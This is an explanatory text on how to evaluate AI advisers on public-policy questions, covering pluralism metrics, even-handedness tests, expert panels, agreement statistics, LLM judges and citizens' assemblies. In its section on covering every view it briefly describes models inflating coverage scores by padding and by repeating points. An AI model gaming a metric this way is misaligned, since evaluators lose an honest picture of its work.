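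Post-training made the replies mention renewable energy far more often, and social and political approaches and alternative economic systems less often. The odds of a reply mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the larger post-trained models as in the smaller base models (a log-odds ratio of 3.8). The odds are the chance that a reply mentions the topic divided by the chance that it doesn't.

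Peter and colleagues describe the topic as almost 50 times more likely to appear, but that treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of chances. If a base model mentions renewable energy in 20% of its replies, its odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 45 gives odds of 11.25, or a chance of 11.25/12.25, which is 92%. The topic would then appear about 4.6 times as often, which is still a large change.

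The team repeated the test on poverty and homelessness. Post-training made the model more likely to mention universal basic income (log-odds ratio 3.3) and less likely to mention reform of landlords' practices (−3.1). A drop that large would take a remedy from 20% of the base model's replies to about 1% after post-training. A council asking how to reduce homelessness would probably not see landlord reform in the first reply.

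This finding is harder to interpret because the team asked for a one-sentence answer, and often for the "best" solution. A consistent adviser with a well-founded view would give the same answer all 50 times. The study therefore measures a model's first answer, not the full range it could give if asked for alternatives. When the team told four newer commercial models to brainstorm varied solutions before answering, some of the lost topics returned, but alternative economic systems remained rare.

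A base model is also a questionable reference standard, because some of the ideas lost in post-training may be bad. Peter and colleagues accept this and say the aim should be to keep the valuable topics. A single council can make up for a narrow first answer by asking a second question. But if a hundred councils ask similar models and stop at the first answer, they may all start from the same remedy.

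### Covering every reasonable view

An evaluator can check whether a single reply from a language model gives every reasonable answer to a question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the political term "Overton window", which means the range of opinions that public debate treats as acceptable. The paper counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

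Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this definition into a score. They recruited 1,208 people to mirror the US population and used 60 questions on politics, work, religion and family life. Each participant answered three of the questions in their own words, rated how well replies from eight models represented their view, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5. The model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions.

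On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. A reply that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the measure weights each view by the number of people who hold it. If 61% of participants held one of the two views and 5% held the other, the reply would score 0.66 on this version.

The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted measure. The best replies from all eight together would have scored only 0.69. They averaged 0.48 on the weighted measure, slightly below the 0.52 a model would get by covering only the largest group on each question.

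These low scores partly reflect a strict threshold. Suppose five homeowners rate a reply 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Three of them feel mostly or fully represented, but the average of 3.8 is below the threshold, so the reply doesn't count as covering the group's view. It would still meet Poole-Dayan and colleagues' formal definition, which requires only that a majority of the group feel represented.

Collecting human ratings is expensive, so the researchers also tested an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 15 most political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. They calculated this by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time with the judge's and keeping the human ratings of the other seven, which makes a high correlation much easier to reach. If all eight models are ranked by the judge's published scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about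 0.26. The models' scores were close together, so small errors can change the order, but the judge made one large error by ranking Claude 3.7 Sonnet first when people ranked it seventh.

A model can also raise its coverage by padding. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest pairing coverage with validity:

- Coverage is the number of supported views in the reply divided by the number of supported views that exist.
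- Validity is the number of supported views in the reply divided by the number of all views in the reply.

Suppose a survey of the town finds six supported views on building heights. One reply presents four views, three of them from the survey, so its coverage is 50% and its validity is 75%. A padded reply presents 12 views, five of them from the survey. Its coverage is 83%, but its validity is only 42%, and a councillor has to read seven views that nobody in the survey supported.

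Repetition is another form of padding, so evaluators have to count two wordings of the same view as one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for coverage repeated itself much more than one also rewarded for keeping its points distinct. Scoring answers for validity, however, penalises good suggestions that nobody in the survey had thought of, even though the list of possible solutions to a wicked problem is never complete.

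Both measures depend on who draws up the list of supported views. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, the participants draw it up, which gives the public more say than a list written by the developer. But a survey of current residents would miss people who cannot afford to move to the town. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* takes its list from natural crowd responses, which favours people who join such discussions. Wu and Bodhwani found four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four used a whole population as the reference, and none checked which views particular groups, such as renters, considered reasonable.

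Popularity can also put false claims on the list. Suppose a third of the town believes that six-storey blocks would make the river flood, and engineers have shown that they would not. The belief still counts as reasonable under the test of popular agreement. Keeping it on the list rewards the adviser for presenting an error as a legitimate view, but removing it means the evaluator is no longer just measuring opinion. It is better to check the flooding claim against the evidence and keep the underlying concern that new buildings might damage existing homes.

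### Treating opposing sides alike

Even-handedness tests measure whether a model treats opposing requests equally well, so they don't need a full list of views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes a request from two opposing political perspectives, such as a Democratic and a Republican position on healthcare. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score poorly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

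On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic later reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The company designed the test and used its own model as the grader, although Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher than its models. It also ran its own models with instructions that encourage even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them.

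The grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. But two AI graders can agree and both be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one of the replies hadn't engaged with the request.

A high score means that the two replies match, but two equally shallow replies could also match. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its replies. This is unsurprising because many of the prompts ask for a persuasive essay, but a council usually sees only one reply, so it may not see the opposing views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier measure of political slant and found that models that covered more views tended to look more slanted (a correlation of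 −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, so the pattern could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to use one measure in place of the other.

In the corridor case, an evaluator could ask the adviser to make the best case for six storeys, then the best case for keeping two. This would test whether it can argue both sides equally well, but not what it does when the council simply asks what to do. It would also leave out the shopkeepers, who have mixed feelings about building and don't fit on either side.

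### Whether to recommend or set out the options

Anthropic's guidelines tell Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions. The company argues that a model fails to respect users' independence when it presses one side's case. This argument is part of a wider dispute about whether an adviser should recommend an option or only explain the choices.

The best argument for only explaining the options is that a language model lacks the authority to choose between them. Choosing a height means deciding whose interests come first, and voters can remove councillors who choose badly but not a language model. Busy councillors may also adopt a recommendation without noticing the value judgement it contains. Because the same few models advise many councils, even a slight preference for one kind of solution could shape streets across a whole country. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI assistants,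 accordingly has the adviser supply evidence and show what would happen under different choices, while the user decides. Rittel held a similar view of computers in general. He criticised expert systems and wanted machines to strengthen people's thinking as glasses strengthen their sight.

Supporters of recommendations can reply that a list of options is never neutral. The adviser chooses what to include, what to put first and which drawbacks to mention, and an even tone makes those choices harder to notice. A recommendation is easier to challenge. A homeowner can ask why 5% off the rent is worth more than daylight, but has less to argue with when the adviser says only that both matter. Weighing the considerations is also the hardest part of the work, and a small town with no planning staff has to do it alone if the adviser stops short of it. Human planners routinely make recommendations to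 elected councils, which keep the right to decide.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people react to each kind of advice. Physicians saw a single recommended treatment, several options to consider or a list of options to avoid. Seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Five physicians who saw several options found the conflicting suggestions confusing or uncomfortable, and 23 participants would have preferred advice on what to do over advice on what to avoid. These are small numbers out of the 158 people who left comments. Doctors treating sepsis also agree on the goal, so the findings may not apply to problems where people disagree about it.

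*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked people which AI adviser they would consult about a dilemma. In 40% of cases they picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision, in 31% the one that agreed with them on both, and in 29% the one that reached their decision for other reasons. Some people apparently want a recommendation to challenge their view, which makes them less likely to simply obey it. The figures cover only whom people chose to consult, not whether they decided better afterwards.

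The argument from authority applies to value judgements and is much weaker for forecasts and causal claims. An adviser that refuses to say which height would lower rents the most is withholding analysis that the council would lose nothing by hearing. The adviser can therefore take a position on what each option would do and let the council rank its priorities. If councillors ask which option it would choose, it can answer and state the ranking it used.

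## Judging the advice by expert panel

An adviser can state its priorities openly and still be wrong about rents, buses or building costs. Most councillors would struggle to spot such mistakes, so evaluators often ask subject experts to judge the advice. Their judgements become the reference standard, so advice counts as good if they score it highly or would have made the same choice.

### Setting up a panel

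Suppose the council wants to compare three replies about the bus route, one from its AI adviser, one from a rival system and one from a human planner. An evaluator recruits a housing economist, a transport planner and a conservation architect, and writes a rubric with criteria such as "reports the evidence accurately". The experts rate the replies blind, without knowing who or what wrote each one. They work alone so that a confident colleague can't sway the others. The evaluator then measures how far their scores agree.

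The experts may then discuss their differences. If the planner points out that the sewer under the road can't serve six-storey blocks, the others will want to revise their scores. But junior experts may also defer to senior ones for no good reason. An evaluator who keeps the scores from before and after the discussion can see who changed theirs and ask why.

Blinding matters because some experts distrust anything a machine wrote, while others are too impressed by it. Safaei and Longo (2024), in *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, asked two panels of retired senior public servants to rate briefing notes against a rubric. Software had written some of the notes, people had written others, and the rest were software drafts that people had edited. Only one panel knew that the experiment involved AI. Safaei and Longo concluded that the software couldn't write useful briefings on its own, though its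 drafts might help human analysts. Newer models have made that verdict out of date, but the two-panel design is still a good way to look for prejudice about AI if the evaluator assigns experts to the panels at random and recruits enough of them.

Experts also need time to check the advice they rate. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026), 27 people with backgrounds such as economics and insurance rated three models' explanations of whether Chinese workers would join a pension scheme. Each person scored 36 explanations, three for each of 12 cases, for soundness and completeness. The median time was 37.7 minutes, or about a minute per explanation. In that time a rater can notice whether a text reads well but can hardly check its reasoning.

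The choice of cases can also favour one side. The researchers' own model predicted correctly in eight of the 12 pension cases, while the untrained version they compared it with was right in only three. If correct predictions tend to come with sounder explanations, this selection gave their model an advantage.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another without meeting. Researchers at RAND developed it in the 1950s, originally for military forecasting. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. The experts then revise their answers or defend them. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop changing much or the agreed number of rounds is complete.

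Suppose four experts estimate how many homes developers would complete along the bus route in ten years under a six-storey limit. Their first answers are 100, 250, 300 and 600. One of them explains, anonymously, that a third of the plots have leases with 15 years to run. The expert who said 600 didn't know this and lowers the estimate to 350, while the one who said 100 had assumed all the plots had such leases and raises it to 200. The range shrinks from 500 homes to 150 because one expert shared a fact that two others didn't know.

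The same experts might also rate the recommendation to allow six storeys. If the architect gives it 1 out of 5 in every round because daylight matters more to her than rent, further rounds can't turn up a fact that would change her mind. She may still raise her score eventually because she is tired of disagreeing with the others. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, but she can still see from the summary that she is in the minority. A facilitator who judges success only by convergence would wrongly take her higher score as a sign that she had come to agree.

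In the policy Delphi, a variant Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, the facilitator looks for the strongest opposing positions, and the reasons for them, instead of consensus. This suits wicked problems better. The result is a set of arguments for the council to consider, so it can't be used directly to score an adviser.

### Measuring agreement

Evaluators often report a panel's average rating, which can hide a complete split. If four experts rate one reply 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another 1, 1, 5 and 5, both average 3. Everyone found the first reply mediocre, so a better draft might please them all. Better drafting may not settle the disagreement over the second, which half of the panel loved and half thought terrible.

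Simply counting how often experts agree can mislead as well, because some agreement is luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six of them. Both use 0 most of the time, so they would match on about 56% of items even if they had handed out the same labels at random. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

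α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The two observers' ratings give an alpha of only 0.095. Alpha works for any number of raters, for several kinds of scale, and when some ratings are missing.

For numerical ratings, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings. Observed disagreement uses pairs of ratings for the same reply, while expected disagreement uses every pair, including ratings for different replies. In the table below, the economist, planner and architect (in that order) rate three replies on two criteria.

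| | "Reports the evidence accurately" | "Recommends the best option" |
|---|---|---|
| Reply recommending A | 5, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 1 |
| Reply recommending B | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Reply recommending C | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.44 | 5.78 |
| Expected disagreement | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Alpha | 0.90 | −0.28 |

On the evidence criterion, the three pairs of experts differ by 1, 0 and 1 in their ratings of the reply for A, so their squared differences average 0.67. The average is also 0.67 for C and is 0 for B, so the observed disagreement, averaged across the three replies, is 0.44. The nine ratings together form 36 pairs, whose squared differences average 4.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/4.5, or 0.90.

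On the recommendation criterion, only the architect's ratings change. She thinks the reply for A has the best evidence and the worst recommendation. The set of nine numbers is unchanged, so the expected disagreement is still 4.5, but the observed disagreement rises to 5.78 and alpha falls below zero. Negative values can come from small samples or from systematic disagreement, and here the architect's order is the exact reverse of the economist's. Combining the two criteria into one "quality" score would lose the most useful result, that the panel agrees about the evidence and disagrees about what to do.

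Some evaluators treat a fixed value of alpha as a pass mark. A university lecture on annotation, *COSI 230B 2025 Lecture 10 IAA III* (2025), describes any alpha below 0.67 as not reliable enough. A fixed threshold makes sense for labels with a right answer, such as whether a film review is positive. For policy advice, a low alpha may mean that the rubric is vague, that the experts were careless or that they want different things, and alpha alone doesn't show which.

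Alpha also depends on how much the replies vary. Suppose three experts give one good reply 5, 4 and 5, a second 4, 5 and 5, and a third 5, 5 and 4. The experts never differ by more than a point, but alpha is −0.33 because the scores vary so little that these small differences look like chance. A panel of three housing economists with the same training, however, might reach 0.9 on every criterion, including the choice between rent and daylight. High agreement shows that the experts share a standard, but not that tenants, shopkeepers and homeowners should accept it.

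### Ranking advice on Chinese social security

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, compared recommendations from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and human researchers. They chose ten papers that *Chinese Social Security Review* had published in 2024, on subjects such as pensions and care for older people. They cut out each paper's recommendations and asked the models to write new ones from what was left. Three experts read the same shortened papers and ranked the three sets of recommendations blind. Ke, Zhou and Zhao didn't give the experts a rubric, because fixed criteria might have hidden unexpected strengths and weaknesses.

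DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o came last on nine. The human researchers were usually second, but came first on family care for disabled older people. When the experts' written comments were sorted into common themes, DeepSeek-R1 did better than the humans on systematic design, specific measures and numerical targets, but worse on controlling costs and risks and on making proposals that local officials could carry out.

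These comments are more useful than the ranking. One of the papers was about delivery riders' insurance. DeepSeek-R1 proposed that riders earning less than 60% of the average local wage should pay pension contributions on a base of 40–50%, and it included a timetable for reform. A finance ministry might care more about whether the scheme is affordable, and could reasonably rank DeepSeek-R1 second without disputing any of the comments.

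The blinding was flawed. The models wrote bullet points and the humans wrote paragraphs, so the three judges could easily have told them apart. To prevent this, Ke and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, one of the models being judged, condense the human text into bullet points. Other experts checked that the meaning had survived, but condensing a paragraph can still remove the detail that makes a proposal convincing, and detail was one of DeepSeek-R1's main advantages. The judges may also have recognised proposals from a leading journal in their own field.

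The published ranking doesn't show how much the experts agreed. Ke and colleagues averaged the three experts' ranks for each paper and then ranked the averages. If all three experts put DeepSeek-R1 first, the humans second and GPT-4o third, the final ranks are 1, 2 and 3. If one expert reverses the order, the averages are 1.67, 2 and 2.33, and the final ranks are the same.

Ke and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o because its Chinese training made it more familiar with local conditions. That may be part of the explanation, but the models differ in other ways. For example, DeepSeek-R1, unlike GPT-4o, reasons at length before it answers. Comparing one model from each country isn't enough to separate the causes. Both models are also now well behind the best.

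### Homelessness policy in four cities

Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, asked experts to choose between policies themselves instead of rating finished advice. They wrote 40 scenarios each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau, plus ten not tied to any city. In each scenario, a non-profit organisation faces a dilemma about homelessness and has four policies to choose from. Each policy is labelled with items from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, such as bodily health and affiliation (living with others and being treated with dignity).

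The benchmark has 170 scenarios, but the expert rankings cover far fewer. Two experts each from Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend ranked the policies in ten local scenarios, and there were no experts for Macau. The researchers told the experts there was no single correct answer. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, had local rankings from only one expert per city. Le Coz and colleagues added a second expert per city in January 2026, which made it possible to compare GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other.

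| City | GPT-4.1 and an expert: same first choice | Two experts: same first choice | GPT-4.1 and an expert: rank correlation | Two experts: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The rank correlation here is Kendall's tau, on which 1 again means identical orders.

In South Bend, the two experts made the same first choice in two of ten scenarios, less often than the 25% expected from picking at random from four policies. It is therefore hard to argue that a 50% match with one expert means GPT-4.1 was wrong half the time.

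Le Coz and colleagues say that the model's agreement with experts often equals or exceeds the experts' agreement with each other. In Johannesburg, the model's agreement was higher on first choices, by the equivalent of half a scenario. On the full rankings, however, the two experts agreed with each other much more closely than the model agreed with them. The samples are too small for either comparison to be strong evidence.

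In the ten scenarios that named no city, GPT-4.1 made the same first choice as the Johannesburg expert 20% of the time, the Barcelona expert 40% and the South Bend expert 60%. The model and the questions were the same each time, so using a different expert as the standard could triple its score. Le Coz and colleagues hypothesize that American sources may dominate the model's training data. But each city had only one expert, so the differences could reflect the individual experts' views rather than their cities' outlooks.

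GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the scenarios and policies, which the researchers and experts then reviewed. Le Coz and colleagues argue that this isn't circular, because writing options is a different task from choosing between them. But the experts could rank only the policies on the list. Peter and colleagues found that post-training made a model much less likely to suggest reforming landlords' practices. If GPT-4.1 has a similar tendency and left such a reform off the list, no expert could have ranked it first.

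The experts also often chose policies that built skills or community ties, while GPT-4.1 tended to choose ones that protected people from immediate physical danger. For people living in their vehicles in South Bend, an expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms, and GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park. The researchers suspect that the model's choices take too little account of local conditions. But someone sleeping in a car tonight might also choose the car park, and low agreement with the experts doesn't show which choice is better.

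### What the simulation added

To avoid relying only on opinion, Le Coz and colleagues simulated some of the policies. They used an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individual characters follow rules of behaviour. The model had been built for Barcelona, so they used three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had chosen differently. DeepSeek-R1 read each policy and adjusted the characters' rules. The researchers then ran the simulation ten times with each policy and ten times without, using 80 characters over two simulated months.

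GPT-4.1's policies did slightly better than the expert's. In one scenario, its policy raised the homeless characters' average satisfaction with their sense of belonging by 0.021, while the expert's lowered it by 0.036. In another, the two policies' results were within 0.003 of each other on every need. The significance tests compared each policy with having no policy, so they don't show that GPT-4.1's choices were significantly better than the expert's.

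The weakest step is translating policy into behaviour. If DeepSeek-R1 underestimated how much a peer support group helps people, the simulation would reproduce the mistake. More runs would make the averages more precise but not more accurate. A policy that helps people into permanent housing may also need years to work, and a two-month simulation would mostly record its early effects. Someone still has to decide how much belonging matters compared with safety.

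### Caseworkers and official scores

The language models in *Street-Level AI* didn't closely match the official vulnerability scores or the caseworkers' decisions in St Louis, but the scores didn't closely match the decisions either. *Street-Level AI* measured how often a ranking placed a household that received intensive help above one that didn't, which guessing would do 50% of the time. For single adults, the better of two official scores achieved 69% and rankings by a small Llama model about 62%. For families and young people, neither official score got above 57%. A model that copied the official scores perfectly would therefore still have looked like a poor predictor of the caseworkers' decisions.

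Part of the mismatch arises because caseworkers can only offer housing that is available on the day, whatever they judge best. Another part may come from a difference in values. The official system puts the most vulnerable households first. In a separate test with ten pairs of households, the researchers showed eight models only predictions of who would become homeless again, and seven favoured the household at lower risk. That choice makes sense if the aim is for the help to last, but it conflicts with the official system's priority.

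A more basic problem was that the ranking models were inconsistent from run to run. Two runs of the same model on the same households produced rankings with correlations between 0.03 and 0.48. The researchers used only two small models for this part because the households' answers were confidential and had to stay on the researchers' own computers. Larger models may well be more consistent.

### Language models as judges

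Experts are slow and expensive, so many evaluators have them rate a sample and use an LLM judge for the rest. They adjust the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to the experts', much as Deng and colleagues did for Urban Planning Bench.

*PolicyLLM* (2026) reports strong agreement between an LLM judge and human experts on open-ended policy questions, with a correlation of 0.87 and 94% of the judge's scores within one point of the experts'. The "senior" experts were doctoral candidates in public policy, so the judge had learnt to mark as they do. That may be fine for checking whether an answer applies a policy correctly, but it's a narrow standard for deciding whether the policy is fair.

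LLM judges can seem to agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an LLM judge compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The comparison covered only ten pairs, each judged by five experts. A judge can get the higher figure by siding with the majority when experts disagree. If five experts split three to two, two of them picked at random agree 40% of the time, but the judge agrees with 60% of them.

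A similar effect appears in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), where 16 experts rated AI advice on business decisions. The average correlation between two experts was only 0.158, partly because nearly all the scores were high. The LLM judge had a substantially higher correlation with the experts' average, and the researchers concluded that it tracked expert opinion more consistently than any single expert tracked another. But an average is easier to track than one expert's ratings, because individual quirks cancel out. If every pair of experts had a correlation of 0.158, each expert would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, so a judge would have to exceed 0.34 to do better than a single expert.

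A judge may also use the scale differently from the experts, even after calibration. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on pairs of replies in which one had already been preferred to the other. The preferred replies often scored above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Scores also changed when a judge rated the same reply again. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), experts, crowd workers and language models produced very different spreads of scores for the same criterion, which suggests that each group interpreted it differently.

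Adding more LLM judges may not recover what individual judges miss. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used the combined scores of a group of LLM judges to predict human ratings. Depending on the rubric, between 55% and nearly 100% of the variation in the human ratings remained unexplained. Some of that variation is probably carelessness, which no judge should reproduce. But a held-out human rater was closer to the human reference than the LLM judges were, so the humans shared something that the judges had missed. Training the judges widened their range of scores but did not bring the scores closer to people's opinions.

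Evidence is mixed on whether language models favour their own work when they act as judges. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) found signs of this preference when models scored policy recommendations, whereas *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found that judges treated text from their own model family like any other. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later research has linked the preference to how familiar a text seems to the judge, as well as to which model wrote it. If so, a judge might mark down an unusual proposal for the bus route simply because it is unfamiliar.

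Evaluators can test a judge's consistency without any experts. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) counted circular preferences, in which a judge prefers reply 1 to reply 2, reply 2 to reply 3, and reply 3 to reply 1. To calculate a coefficient of consistency, they divided the number of circles by the largest number possible and subtracted the result from one. Four replies can produce at most two circles, so a judge with one circle scores 0.5. They also checked whether each model gave the same ranking when they ran it again. A Llama model had the best coefficient on all four of their datasets, but a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a consistent bias. For example, a judge could pass both tests and still always mark down advice that favours tenants.

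### Experts and value judgements

People trust a housing economist on rents because she knows the research and others can check her past forecasts, but she has no comparable record on whether cheaper rent is worth a darker kitchen. When a panel prefers the reply that recommends A, its verdict reflects both knowledge that most residents lack and priorities that carry no more authority than the residents' own.

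One argument for panels is that experts often understand what is at stake better than anyone else involved. A person who has worked with homeless people for twenty years knows how isolation harms them, while a councillor may never have thought about it. Her knowledge is a good reason to listen to her, but it is mostly knowledge about consequences. She can explain what isolation does to homeless people and still let them say how they would weigh it against a safe place to park. Le Coz and colleagues chose experts for their work on homelessness, not for having been homeless.

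In *AI and the experts*, Alia, Anderson and colleagues (2026) mention two weaknesses of experts, anchoring (sticking too closely to a first figure or idea) and a reluctance to offer unpopular advice. A panel that avoids unpopular options would mark down an AI adviser for proposing one, even if the evidence for it was strong. Alia and colleagues plan to compare AI and expert recommendations on agriculture with the policies that governments eventually chose.

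Whoever chooses the panel can determine which reply scores higher. With the economist, planner and architect from the earlier table, the reply recommending A averages 3.33 for its recommendation and the one recommending C averages 2.67. If the evaluator replaces the economist with a second architect who shares the first one's priorities, A's average falls to 2 and C's rises to 4, even though every panel member is qualified and rates honestly. Publishing how the panel was chosen would let a tenant object, but it wouldn't make the panel neutral, because there is no agreed proportion of economists to architects.

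### Keeping the whole range of judgements

Some researchers refuse to reduce a panel's ratings to one label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that many rating tasks have more than one reasonable answer, and that forcing each rater to choose one discards information.

Suppose ten experts are asked whether a reply is fair to homeowners. Three think only "yes" is reasonable, three think only "no" is, and four could defend either. If those four all choose "yes", the panel favors "yes" by seven to three. An LLM judge might rate the same answers reasonable in the same proportions over ten runs, but answer "no" whenever both are reasonable. It would answer "no" in seven runs, and an evaluator would conclude that it disagreed with the panel. Guerdan and colleagues would let raters select every answer they find reasonable.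 The experts and the judge would then have identical results, with three selecting only "yes", three only "no", and four both.

The method used to validate AI judges can change which judge an evaluator trusts. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of text. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one their method selected. Toxicity ratings are simpler than planning advice, but the same mechanism applies wherever raters can see a case for more than one answer.

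Some disagreement between experts comes from error and isn't worth keeping. An expert may rate a reply 1 out of 5 because she misread it or was in a hurry, and Guerdan and colleagues separate such errors from real differences of interpretation. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can ask experts to rate a few replies again a month later. If the architect rates the reply for option A as 1 both times and gives the same reason, her score probably reflects a settled view. If her rating changes from 1 to 4, the evaluator should ask her why before reporting that the experts disagree.

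A full set of ratings is also hard to use for a council that has to vote on Tuesday. If two experts rate the advice 5 and two rate it 1, councillors still don't know what to do, but they know to ask for the experts' reasons, which they wouldn't learn from an average of 3. If the two low scores came from a mistake about the sewer, the adviser can correct it. If they came from a concern about daylight, the councillors know that informed people object to the advice, though four experts can't tell them how many residents would object too.

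## Judging the advice by public deliberation

The council could use a survey to learn how many residents object to six storeys, but most would answer without having seen the evidence on rents or heard from anyone on the other side. A mini-public is a smaller group of citizens, chosen by lot to mirror a population, that has time to study and discuss an issue before giving its opinion. Its members have the priorities of tenants, shopkeepers and homeowners, which experts can only guess at, and by the end they know far more about the subject than most voters do.

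### From the lottery to the final survey

Organisers start by inviting a random sample of the population, usually 10,000 to 30,000 people. Those who accept go into a second lottery (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, *From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026). It fills 30 to 200 places so that the members match the population in age, gender, income and other traits. Politicians and people with a professional interest in the outcome can't take part. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) describes a Swiss assembly on health costs whose organisers contacted 22,000 people to fill 100 places.

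Suppose the corridor council invites 10,000 residents by letter and 400 accept, of whom 300 own their homes and 100 rent. Half the town rents, so a lottery for 50 places has to take 25 people from each group. A tenant who accepted has a one in four chance of a place, and a homeowner one in twelve. The final group has the right number of tenants, but all of them accepted the invitation, and they may have more free time or stronger opinions than tenants who did not.

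The members then spend between a day and several months learning about the issue from experts and interested parties. They discuss it in small groups, usually with a neutral facilitator, and then all meet to compare conclusions. A large citizens' assembly has about 100 members who meet for around 20 days, while a citizens' council may have only 15 who meet for one or two days. Members typically finish by agreeing on recommendations, and organisers often pass on only those with more than 75% support to the government, which doesn't have to accept them.

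The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. A random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. Everyone then answers the survey again, so an evaluator can see how far informed discussion moved each opinion. Participants don't have to agree on a recommendation.

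### What an evaluator can learn from residents

| Use | What the residents do | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score the adviser's reply after studying the issue | Whether informed residents find the advice sound and fair |
| Reference standard | Reach their own conclusions without seeing the reply | How close the advice comes to informed public opinion |
| Measuring reasoning | Answer a survey about their reasons and their choices | How well the reasons and the choices fit together |

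An evaluator who wants both ratings and an independent conclusion has to collect the conclusion first, so that the adviser's reply doesn't anchor the members.

A mini-public's conclusion is also a poor answer key. If 28 of 50 members prefer option A and 22 prefer option C, an adviser that recommends C agrees with 44% of the best-informed residents in town, and a different voting rule might have picked option B. The members' reasons and conditions are more useful. For example, most supporters of A might drop it if the council couldn't guarantee the affordable homes. The evaluator can then check whether the adviser noticed how much support for A depends on that guarantee.

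### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 Tessler and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine in an influential early experiment with AI in deliberation. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that the "unforced force of the better argument" should prevail in public debate. Participants wrote their opinions on a question, and a language model turned them into candidate statements for the whole group. The participants rated and criticised the statements, and the model revised them. Participants often preferred the revised statements to ones written by human mediators.

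Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that a high rating shows only that people find a statement acceptable. They may have understood one another and worked out common ground, or the model may have found wording that nobody minded. The ratings would look the same in both cases, so the 2024 result leaves both explanations open. Flechtner doesn't say the result is wrong, but suggests also surveying participants about their reasons.

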